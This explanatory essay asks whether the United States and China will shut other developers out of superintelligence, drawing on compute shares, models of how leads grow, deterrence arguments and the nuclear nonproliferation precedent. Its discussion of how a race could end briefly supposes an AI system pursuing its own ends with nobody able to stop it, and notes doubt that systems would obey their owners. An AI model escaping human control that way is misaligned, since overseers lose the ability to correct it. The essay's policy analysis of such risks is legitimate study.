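# Will the United States and China shut out other AI developers and leave the world with a few superintelligences?

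## What the forecast says and what must be true for it to hold

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The forecast is that the first country or countries to build it will make sure nobody else does. They may begin by offering other governments some money and technology in return for staying out. Where offers fail, they will use pressure, and in the end force. The United States and China lead the world in AI and are the most likely to build superintelligence first. Under this forecast, the two would hold it between them, perhaps in very few systems, and everyone else would depend on what they chose to share.

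People who expect this often compare it with nuclear weapons, whose first owners later backed a treaty against their spread. They think exclusion from superintelligence would harm a country more, because a country without nuclear weapons can still develop other technologies. Superintelligence would do much of the inventing itself, so a country without it could fall behind in medicine, industry and weapons at once, with no obvious way to catch up. Some of them use the forecast to argue for banning superintelligence, at least for now, though the forecast could be right even if the ban were a bad idea.

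The forecast contains two claims. The first is exclusion, meaning that the leaders stop or slow everyone else. The second is a lasting settlement in which the leaders tolerate each other. Evidence for exclusion is not automatically evidence for a settlement, and may even count against it.

### Superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

Segal treats superintelligence as hypothetical in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Segal writes that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably as developers make them larger and use more data and computing power. Other researchers are more sceptical.

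Since September 2026 the US government has used almost the same word for something much broader. In an executive order of September 29, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), President Donald Trump told federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The order uses the definition that US law already had for AI. That definition, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), covers a machine-based system that can, for goals that humans define, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which would include a spam filter.

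That definition may change. According to the law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the order also requires the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a new one for Congress to enact. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, has predicted that Congress will reserve the term for models that meet or come close to the old, high standard.

The two senses are easy to confuse, because an agreement with China in the same month used the same term. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries and said that both sides would call the technology by that name (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI in general and to open a channel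 for incidents. The White House did not specify what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Anyone who takes the term in its older sense will conclude that the two governments have begun to bargain over superintelligence.

Spelling is the best guide to what the term means. The technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" for the hypothetical system, while the administration writes "Super Intelligence" for AI of any kind. Officials do not follow this strictly. Giella found a State Department page that describes a supply-chain initiative as an effort on "Super Intelligence" but later uses "AI" four times.

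### What it takes to build a frontier model, and to hold one

A frontier developer is an organisation that can train models at or near the best capability that exists at the time. In the first and largest stage of training, a program feeds the model enormous quantities of text and other data. It repeatedly compares the model's predictions with what comes next and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to reduce the error. Later stages adjust the same numbers again, for instance by rewarding tasks done well. Once training ends, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model, and anyone with the file that contains them and enough chips can run it.

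All this adjusting takes compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. For example, Mistral, a company in Paris, trained its trillion-parameter Large 4 model in roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Developers also need compute after training, because every running copy of a model occupies chips.

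Chips are also the most obvious thing to withhold. Persuasion, an online magazine, describes an unusually narrow supply chain in which TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make them, and the leading designs come overwhelmingly from Nvidia in the United States. A government with authority over such a firm can impose export controls, which require its permission before goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons.

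Weights are harder to restrict because they are files, which are easy to copy, and some developers give them away. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source models, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Claude and GPT, the best-known American models, are neither. Customers can use them only through an API, an online interface that the developer can close.

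Open weights protect a country from exclusion less than open source would. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A country that downloads such a model can use it, alter it and keep it whatever Washington or Beijing later decides, but it still has to work out how to train the next one and find the chips to do so.

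### Who is at the frontier in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models. In late October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combined nine tests of office work, coding, science and general ability into one index. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top five places, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the index with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

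In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a different leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on their own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. The order at the top therefore depends on the test and the month, but the same few developers keep appearing there. Meta and SpaceX's AI arm also train large models, and Meta's Muse Wonder came first in one of the nine tests in the October index.

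The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek. All four have released open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in October, close behind Google, and beat every American model on one of the nine tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the model is about three months behind the best closed models.

There are few developers outside these two countries, and Mistral is the main one. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company published the model's weights in late October after three more weeks of training. Mistral called it the best open-weight model for coding and stressed that it was trained in Europe. Mistral used its own European data centres, but the chips were Nvidia's, so Europe's best hope of independence relies on an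 American supplier.

Segal's figures for compute show much the same pattern as the rankings. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of the chips that train and run AI), China had 15 per cent, and everyone else had 10 per cent. Those shares are more than a year old. The rankings are limited too, because they cover only released models. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the real gap between leaders and followers could be larger or smaller than the public one.

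### Which outcome, and how to count it

"A few countries control AI" could describe several futures, and the forecast does not fit all of them.

| Outcome | Who holds superintelligence | What becomes of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant state | A single country, so far ahead that it can overpower every rival | Exclusion succeeds, but there is no settlement because the other leader is shut out too |
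| Two states, one project each | The United States and China, each with a single national programme | The forecast comes true in its strictest form |
| Two states, several companies each | Perhaps ten developers under two governments | Right about the states, doubtful about "few" |
| Many holders | Other states, more companies, possibly anyone with a download | Exclusion fails |

The top row describes a lead large enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival, which researchers call a decisive strategic advantage. Present conditions look most like two states with several companies each, with some open-weight models already available to anyone. For each country to end up with a single project, both governments would have to merge, nationalise or close domestic firms that currently compete, in addition to shutting out developers in other countries.

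Even if we knew the outcome, the number of superintelligences would depend on whether we counted trained systems, the states that hold them, or running copies. Suppose an American company trains a superintelligence and runs a million copies of it, and Chinese spies then steal the weights. There would be one trained system, two states holding it, and as many running copies as their chips could support. Although both states would have the same weights, the United States could run five copies for every one in China if each devoted all its compute to the system, based on the compute shares Segal gives.

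The right way to count superintelligences depends on the risk. For war and deterrence, what matters is the number of states that can act on their own. For leaks, it is the number of companies, since a theft, sale or careless release can start at any of them. For flaws in the AI itself, it is the number of distinct sets of weights, because a million copies of one model share its defects and may all fail in the same way.

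A country that rents access to an American superintelligence does not hold one itself, and its supplier can end that access. Segal raises the possibility that AI companies, as well as governments, could cut a weaker state off from their models, for example in a dispute over tax or content rules. A world with billions of users could therefore still be an AI oligopoly, in which a few states or companies hold the most capable AI and nobody else can catch up.

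### Four links

For the forecast to come true, four things have to hold together.

1. A lead in AI is worth denying to others, even at the price of lost sales, resentful allies and some risk of war.
2. The leaders have the means to deny it.
3. The denial holds against copying and catching up.
4. The leaders can live with each other.

The forecast can be unlikely even if each step it depends on is likely. For example, if each of the four steps had a 70 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones held, the forecast would have a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. Anyone who puts the forecast above even odds has to think each step very probable, about 84 per cent on average.

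The outcome also depends on which condition fails. If governments decide that denying others access isn't worthwhile, they will let their companies sell to anyone, and the strongest AI may spread through trade. If they lack the means to deny access, or their controls work for only a few years, many actors will probably still end up with the strongest AI, only later. If relations between the two leading states break down, one could become dominant, or a war could leave nobody able to exclude anyone.

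The United States is much better able than China to shut out other developers. The chokepoints in the chip supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. China controls none of them, and a government that can block chip sales to India can also block them to China. Since the forecast is that China will help shut out other developers, it needs an explanation of how China would avoid being shut out itself.

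Whether the United States and China can keep other developers out depends largely on how the technology develops. Segal describes a scenario in which they can, because frontier models continue to need enormous amounts of energy, compute and capital, and AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly. Middle powers, the wealthy or well-armed countries without a comparable frontier developer, would then never catch up. If training gets cheap instead, or if followers can copy much of a leading model's ability by training on its outputs (a method called distillation), a lead may last only months.

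A settlement between the two leaders is hard to reconcile with their motive for excluding everyone else, because the more valuable a lead is, the more reason each has to deny it to the other. According to Berkowitz, Trump has described staying ahead of China as his chief concern in AI, and Kratsios has warned that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. Coexistence also assumes that the systems obey their owners, which *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, flatly rejects. Even with obedient systems, if superintelligence gave its first holder a decisive strategic advantage, the other leader would be the most important competitor to stop. If it gave no more than a strong export industry, neither government would threaten force to keep Brazil or France from building a superintelligence. The forecast therefore needs an advantage between these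 extremes that is still large enough to justify shutting out everyone else, and two holders so evenly matched that neither dares to try to eliminate the other.

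## Why a state with a lead would want to suppress competitors

The usual reason for treating AI differently from other industries is that whoever loses this race could lose everything. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) contrasts this view with the view that AI is an ordinary technological race, in which a country should stay competitive but can survive coming second.

The winner of an AI race would supposedly gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome every rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as a move from today's anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. In a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates four claims that people often conflate: AI could give a state such an advantage, it would be good for the United States to have it, the United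 States could get it soon enough to matter, and racing for it is the best policy even after rivals react. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the rest.

### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known argument for all four in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. His argument begins with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the US-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

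Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, because billions of automated scientists would work on weapons day and night. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would be worth at least 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, about the lead the coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. If AI improved itself very quickly, a lead of months might give the same advantage.

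According to the argument, the leader could also defeat states with nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find their submarines and mobile launchers, millions of tiny drones would sabotage their forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Without a way to overcome nuclear weapons, the leader could beat a country like Iraq but not one like China.

A state also needs to protect its lead only if somebody threatens it. Aschenbrenner thought that China could compete by building faster and by stealing. In a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and security at American laboratories was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the key algorithms or the model weights. He considered a Chinese victory intolerable because a dictator with obedient robot soldiers and police would never have to fear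 a coup or a revolt.

Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty between equals to stop the race to superintelligence would hold, because a country that cheated and got a few months ahead might gain a decisive advantage. Cheating on the nuclear arms control agreements of the 1980s would have brought much less benefit. The United States and the Soviet Union each still had thousands of weapons after those agreements, so secretly building more would have made little difference.

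The essay therefore proposes that the United States and its democratic allies build a lead of perhaps two years and spend part of it on making the systems safe. Once it was clear that they would win, they would ask China and other adversaries to accept a ban on developing their own superintelligence. In return, they would offer a share of the technology's peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in their adversaries' affairs.

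If the plan worked, it would leave one dominant state rather than two, because China is among the countries it would exclude. The proposed deal also depends on a lead that the United States doesn't appear to have. Raschka estimates the gap at about three months, which is close to the two-month lead that would leave no margin for safety, according to the essay.

### Fear of rivals and fear of misuse

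Aschenbrenner also worries about weak states. The US government believes that North Korea has an offensive biological weapons programme but limited ability to genetically modify organisms. Superintelligence could remove that limit, and if the resulting weapons were cheap, terrorists could build them too.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their nonproliferation plan on this fear of misuse. They want to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect threats of sabotage to restrain the great powers, but consider terrorists too unpredictable for that. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that, despite its limited expertise, released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. AI could supply the expertise that such a group lacks.

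Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it helped defenders more than attackers, and would restrict it if attackers had the advantage and could cause a catastrophe. They would restrict biology because a pathogen copies itself while scientists are still working on a vaccine. Attackers also have an advantage against power grids and waterworks, which often run software for years after somebody discovers a flaw in it.

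Under the plan, governments would track chips, companies would protect their models' weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, and public models would refuse dangerous requests except from people, such as virologists, who had proved their identity. Countries would also agree not to release the weights of any model that matched an expert virologist.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't propose keeping the technology from China. They think security good enough to stop the most capable states would take years to build and would drive away talent, since more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They also reject an American bid for a monopoly, because they expect China to sabotage or attack it before it succeeds.

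The two fears lead to different policies. A leading state that fears a dominant rival has reason to completely stop very few countries, perhaps only one, from developing competing AI. Fear of misuse applies to far more people, but it mostly justifies restricting particular abilities and protecting model weights better. It would give Washington a reason to object if Mistral published a model that could design a pandemic pathogen, but not if Mistral kept the same model secure and screened its users.

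The forecast requires a complete ban on nearly everyone, which neither fear supports by itself. The two fears together could support it if the leading states decided that no other developer could be trusted to keep its weights from a rival or a terrorist.

### How a small lead could become decisive

The case for suppression is strongest if a small lead tends to grow. Suppose that a leader's AI has a capability of 1.0 on some scale and a follower's has 0.8. Under steady exponential progress, both improve by 25 per cent a year:

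C(t) = C(0) × 1.25^t

The follower is one year behind, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. It stays one year behind, and the leader always has 1.25 times its capability.

Now suppose that AI does much of the work of AI research, so that better AI improves faster. If the growth rate rises in proportion to capability, then

dC/dt = 0.25 × C², which gives C(t) = C(0) / (1 − 0.25 × C(0) × t)

| Year | Steady progress: leader and follower | Ratio | Accelerating progress: leader and follower | Ratio |
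|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.0 and 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.56 and 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.0 and 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.95 and 1.56 | 1.25 | 4.0 and 2.0 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 2.18 and 1.75 | 1.25 | 8.0 and 2.7 | 3 |
| 3.9 | 2.39 and 1.91 | 1.25 | 40 and 3.6 | 11 |

The follower is exactly one year behind in both cases. Under accelerating progress, it reaches a capability of 4 in year 4, a year after the leader. But by then capability grows much more in a year, so for a short time the leader has far more capable systems than the follower.

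The formula gives the leader infinite capability in year 4, which is impossible. A shortage of chips, electricity or ideas would slow the leader down before then. An early slowdown would soon let the follower catch up, while a late one might leave the leader months to use an overwhelming advantage. The calculation also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, although in practice followers copy.

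Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, allows for copying by modelling the gap between two economies directly. In the simplest version, the gap G in the quality of their technology (the logarithm of the ratio between them) changes at the rate

dG/dt = λG

When λ is negative, knowledge spreads to competitors faster than the leader can use its lead to get further ahead, so the gap shrinks. At λ = −0.14, it halves in about five years. When λ is positive, the lead helps the leader pull further ahead, and at λ = +0.14 the gap doubles in about five years.

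A lead can grow even when λ is negative, because companies that use AI widely learn how to improve it, and better AI gets wider use. β and ρ are the strengths of these two effects. Sytsma shows that, if chips are plentiful, the lead grows whenever β × ρ is greater than the product of the rates at which the gaps in technology and in use would close by themselves. In one example, both rates are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. β and ρ are both 0.9, so β × ρ is 0.81 and the lead grows. In another example, where AI research has stalled, both rates are −0.25, so their product is 0.0625. β × ρ is only 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, so the lead fades.

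When Sytsma simulated thousands of combinations of such numbers, the gap widened in about 80 per cent of them. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the values chosen for λ. The simulation drew λ for technology evenly from the range −0.3 to +0.5, so it was positive in about five draws in eight, which means a technological lead would reinforce itself. Those draws produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps.

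Sytsma tested what would happen if the follower restricted the leader's chips and infrastructure once the leader was five times richer. Strong restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases where technological progress didn't speed up further progress, but in only 12 per cent of the cases where it did. Acting earlier raised the 12 per cent to about 25 per cent. A state that fears falling behind therefore has to act before it knows whether its fear is justified.

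That is dangerous for the leader as well. Suppose that AI takes over AI research, leads keep growing, and the great powers make no agreement. The race could then end in three ways. One side could win outright, an AI system could pursue its own ends with nobody able to stop it, or the losing side could start a war while it still has a chance. War becomes more likely if each side can see the other's progress, because the side that is behind will know that waiting makes its position worse. It is not obvious that the race could instead end in a stable settlement between two holders of superintelligence.

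A leading state would have less reason to treat every competitor as a threat to its survival if progress levels off before AI can do AI research by itself. Access to the best model would not outweigh everything else, so geography, alliances and ordinary military strength would still count. Even so, weaker AI could upset nuclear deterrence or help a few people concentrate power.

### When suppression is worth its cost

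A leader that weighed all this coolly would suppress a competitor when

Δp × L > K

Here Δp is the reduction in the chance of a catastrophic loss, L is the size of that loss, and K is the cost of suppression from lost trade, damaged alliances and retaliation. The figures below are illustrative, with a catastrophic loss valued at $100 trillion and a war between great powers at $50 trillion.

| Action | Reduction in chance of loss | Benefit | Lost trade and goodwill | Added risk of war | Result |
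|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny chips to a rival great power | 2 points | $2 trillion | $1 trillion | 1%, or $0.5 trillion | Suppress |
| Bomb the rival's data centres | 5 points | $5 trillion | $1 trillion | 10%, or $5 trillion | Refrain |
| Deny chips to a friendly middle power | 0.2 points | $0.2 trillion | $0.3 trillion | None | Refrain |

A government can rationally restrict a rival's chips without bombing its data centres. Bombing would more than double the benefit of restricting chips, but it would multiply the expected harm from war by ten. In this example, the government doesn't restrict a friendly country because that country poses so little danger. Restrictions would become worthwhile if they reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.3 percentage points. They could do so if the friendly country's companies were publishing model weights that a hostile state could use.

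The two-point reduction in the first row is the product of four guesses. Without controls, the rival has a 40 per cent chance of building superintelligence first, a 25 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage if it does, and a 40 per cent chance of using that advantage ruinously. The controls have a 50 per cent chance of preventing this.

0.4 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02

If the chance of a decisive advantage is 5 per cent instead of 25, the reduction shrinks to 0.4 points and the benefit to $0.4 trillion. The controls still cost $1.5 trillion, so the leader should drop them. With the other numbers unchanged, the benefit exceeds the cost only if the chance is above about 19 per cent.

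Some people regard defeat by a rival as a practically unlimited loss, because the defeated country might never recover its freedom. On this view, almost any measure that reduces the risk of defeat seems worthwhile. But suppressing competitors could make nuclear war or a loss of control over AI more likely, and those might be irreversible too. If the possible losses are unlimited whether or not a state suppresses its competitors, this reasoning can't show which choice is better.

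### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

The political scientist James Fearon thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) is very unlikely to give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed one. AGI usually means AI that matches humans across most tasks, but Fearon's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) uses the term broadly enough to include superintelligence.

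A state with nuclear weapons is very hard to conquer if it can still destroy some of the attacker's cities after a surprise attack. AI would remove that protection only if it let the attacker destroy virtually all of the defender's weapons at once or stop virtually all of those the defender launched. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time. That involves thousands of steps, which the attacker could never rehearse together. If an attack needed 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, it would succeed about 37 per cent of the time. Superintelligence might improve the odds of each step, but Fearon argues that no leader could know by how much, and a small mistake could lead to the loss of several cities.

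The defender can also cheaply make the problem harder by building decoys, choosing its plans at random, and disconnecting its nuclear command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that arrived by another route. Fearon notes that traffickers get huge quantities of drugs across borders despite great efforts to stop them, and suggests that a desperate state could smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way.

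Great wealth doesn't overcome this protection either. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. If Fearon is right, even a country 100 times richer than its rival might be unable to dictate terms to it. Sytsma treats economic dominance as a capacity and doesn't claim that the richer state could compel the poorer one by force.

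The main difficulty for this argument is speed. A defender can build decoys and new submarines if it has years, but perhaps not if the leader makes decades of military progress in a few months. Fearon replies that the attacker faces delays too, since somebody has to turn an AI's ideas into factories, weapons and trained forces. His reply is convincing for a fleet of drones, which takes time to manufacture, but less so for a cyberattack, which the leader could launch as soon as its AI found a way in.

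Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for a middle case between conquest and stalemate, in which a state might be able to wreck a rival's power grid or win any conventional war but not remove the rival's nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take land from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal land from a country that has them.

A middle power such as Brazil has no nuclear weapons to protect it from an American superintelligence, but the United States does have nuclear weapons, so fear of being conquered is a poor reason for Washington to stop Brazil from building its own. Fearon considers misuse a more serious worry than conquest. AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons, and the United States and China might have a common interest in preventing that, though restrictions would be hard to design because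 biological research has so many good uses.

Mateusz adds that even overwhelming superiority may not let a state impose its will. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to achieve its political goals. Even in Aschenbrenner's example, the coalition that destroyed Iraq's army in 1991 left Saddam Hussein in power. If the race produced powerful new weapons but no decisive advantage, both sides could face a more dangerous version of the Cold War.

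### Whether the race has a finish line

Other critics doubt that there is a single prize to win. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, Graylin argues that AI improves continuously and that competitors soon copy each advance. According to the essay, the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed from 12 to 14 months to two or three by 2026, even as Washington tightened its controls. Chinese models performed within a few per cent of the American leaders at about a tenth of the price. If good models are cheap and plentiful, a country's advantage depends on how well it uses them.

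A three-month lead in AI could disappear before armed forces can use it. Graylin writes that approving a model for sensitive American military work can take more than 12 months, and cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a model that was 20 months old.

This is good evidence that leads have been short, but weaker evidence that they will stay harmless. The follower in the worked example above stays one year behind whether progress is steady or accelerating, so we can't tell from a short, stable lag which is happening. A shrinking lag is more informative, because it suggests that followers are learning from leaders. That could change if AI began to do most AI research and the leading companies kept the results to themselves.

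A state can also lead by having more data centres, even if its models are no better than its competitors'. In a companion essay to *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma argues that economies could diverge even if every country could build frontier models, because a new method that closes the gap in capability wouldn't give a country the data centres it lacks. Two countries with equally good models could therefore run very different numbers of automated workers. This gives the leader a reason to limit other countries' data centres as well as their research. However, a leader that is pulling away through its own growth can more safely leave its competitors alone.

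Graylin also thinks American officials underestimate K, the cost of suppression. He argues that chip controls encourage China to develop its own chips, take customers away from companies in allied countries, and leave Washington with less to bargain with later. He concedes that controls could gain useful time in a war, and he supports narrow ones against biological, nuclear and similar threats. The nonproliferation plan of Hendrycks and colleagues targets much the same threats, although their view of superintelligence is very different.

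But governments will act on their own estimates, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. A state could attack because it feared that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, even if that was technically impossible. Graylin believes that the idea of a decisive advantage already drives American export controls. In the illustrative calculation, an official who puts the chance of such an advantage at 25 per cent will deny chips to the rival, even if the true chance is 5 per cent.

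## What the nuclear precedent shows about leading states and latecomers

American leaders last held what looked like a decisive weapon in 1945, and they tried to keep it to themselves. In 1946 Congress ended most nuclear cooperation even with Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb. Over the next thirty years the United States failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union and several friendly countries, then worked with the Soviet Union to keep it from nearly everyone else. The forecast is that the United States and China will do something similar, so it matters how long the first two superpowers took to cooperate and why they did.

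### From monopoly to partnership

The American monopoly lasted four years. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a US delegate to the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and insisted on keeping its veto. It had an obvious reason to be suspicious, since the plan would have halted Soviet weapons work while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make them. The Baruch Plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

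Some American officers and politicians wanted to attack the Soviet Union before its arsenal grew. The Truman administration rejected the idea in 1950, partly because its planners doubted that an atomic attack would make the Soviets surrender or keep their army out of Western Europe.

A decade later, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to stop China's nuclear programme, but never at the same time. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against the programme, and Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964, a month before China's first test, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack. In 1969, after clashes on the Chinese border, Soviet officials asked Americans how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, and got no encouragement.

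Meanwhile, the United States and the Soviet Union were selling nuclear technology. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe explains that Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden could all build reactors and had few qualms about exporting them. Washington and Moscow decided to compete, hoping that as suppliers they could at least influence what their customers did. President Eisenhower announced the Atoms for Peace programme in December 1953, and a Soviet version followed. In 1957 the two governments helped set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had little authority because many members would not admit them.

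India used this competition to its advantage. The head of its atomic programme, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow in 1955 while the Americans were arranging to build a research reactor near Bombay, and Indian officials then let the Americans wonder what the Soviets had offered. They told the British just enough about talks with France to get a better reactor design on better terms. Canada sold India another reactor, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and an American firm helped design a plant for extracting plutonium, apparently without needing an export licence. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 with plutonium from these facilities. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer with ten possible suppliers can form 210 different groups of four to compete against each other.

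By then the superpowers had changed course and promoted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them. The other members renounced them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. India refused to sign, and its test showed that trade was the weak point in the arrangement. A bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants concentrate the useful form of uranium, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union and five other exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricted sales of both kinds of plant.

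The United States had more trouble with its allies than with the Soviet Union when it tried to restrict nuclear exports. In a review for *Forum, No. 8* by Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), the political scientist Jane Vaynman describes France as the main holdout in the suppliers' talks and the Soviet Union as an early supporter. West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. It resisted American pressure to cancel the deal, but the deal slowed and its most sensitive parts produced little.

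The United States also had to stop allies from arming themselves. South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. According to *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008), Washington threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for an American reactor under construction in South Korea, and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea gave up the plant. Washington put similar pressure on Taiwan in 1975 and 1976. The promise mattered as much as the threat, because an ally that felt abandoned would have had more reason to build a bomb. *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015) ranks the effort to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons alongside containing the Soviet Union and opening up the world economy as an aim of American strategy.

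### Why two enemies would cooperate

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the NPT could not have worked just as a bargain that most countries accepted freely, or just as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. Scholars used to explain it as one or the other.

The argument starts with relations inside each alliance. An ally with nuclear weapons is a stronger partner against the enemy, and well into the 1960s each superpower saw advantages in letting certain allies have them. But a nuclear-armed ally also depends less on the superpower protecting it. France left NATO's military command six years after its first test, and China, which had built its bomb with the help of early Soviet aid, became an enemy of the Soviet Union. Once both superpowers expected the problems caused by nuclear-armed allies to outweigh the benefits, each preferred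 a world in which neither side's allies had the bomb.

Neither superpower could shut out other countries by itself. To stop an ally, a superpower has to threaten it, and the rival superpower can exploit the quarrel by offering the ally protection or technology. Each superpower therefore has to restrain its own allies and refuse to help any country that the other is trying to stop. The two also share the burden of dealing with countries that belong to neither camp.

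Even two superpowers can't coerce everyone, so most countries have to comply willingly. They will if they would rather go without the bomb than live in a neighbourhood where everyone has it, and if they trust somebody to stop their neighbours from getting it. For example, Verdier reports that Sweden's prime minister told the Americans in 1963 that Sweden could build a bomb quickly but did not want to, and that the decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. Pressure on West Germany therefore also helped keep Sweden from building a bomb.

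An invented example shows why the number of determined countries matters. Suppose each superpower gains 60 from stopping the spread, and coercing one determined country sets a superpower back 14. A superpower acting alone gains more than it loses only if it has to coerce four countries or fewer. If the two superpowers share the burden equally, each loses 7 per country, and the limit rises to eight. If the rival instead helps the targets and doubles the loss to 28, the limit for a superpower acting alone falls to two. With nine or more determined countries, each superpower loses more than it gains even when the two cooperate.

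Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on data on how the superpowers reacted when countries stayed out of the treaty or broke it. The results supported the theory, and Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced the number of states with nuclear weapons.

In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a collection of reviews, the historian Leopoldo Nuti argues that US-Soviet cooperation on the Non-Proliferation Treaty came mainly from a shared wish to stabilise Europe rather than from quarrels with France and China. By the 1960s the Soviet Union could devastate the United States, and the two governments had been through crises over Berlin and Cuba. Moscow's main worry was West Germany. One Soviet diplomat said the treaty "is directed against the FRG", the Federal Republic of Germany, but thought that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international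 tension. When India did test one, the Soviet Union did not criticise it, partly because India might help to balance China.

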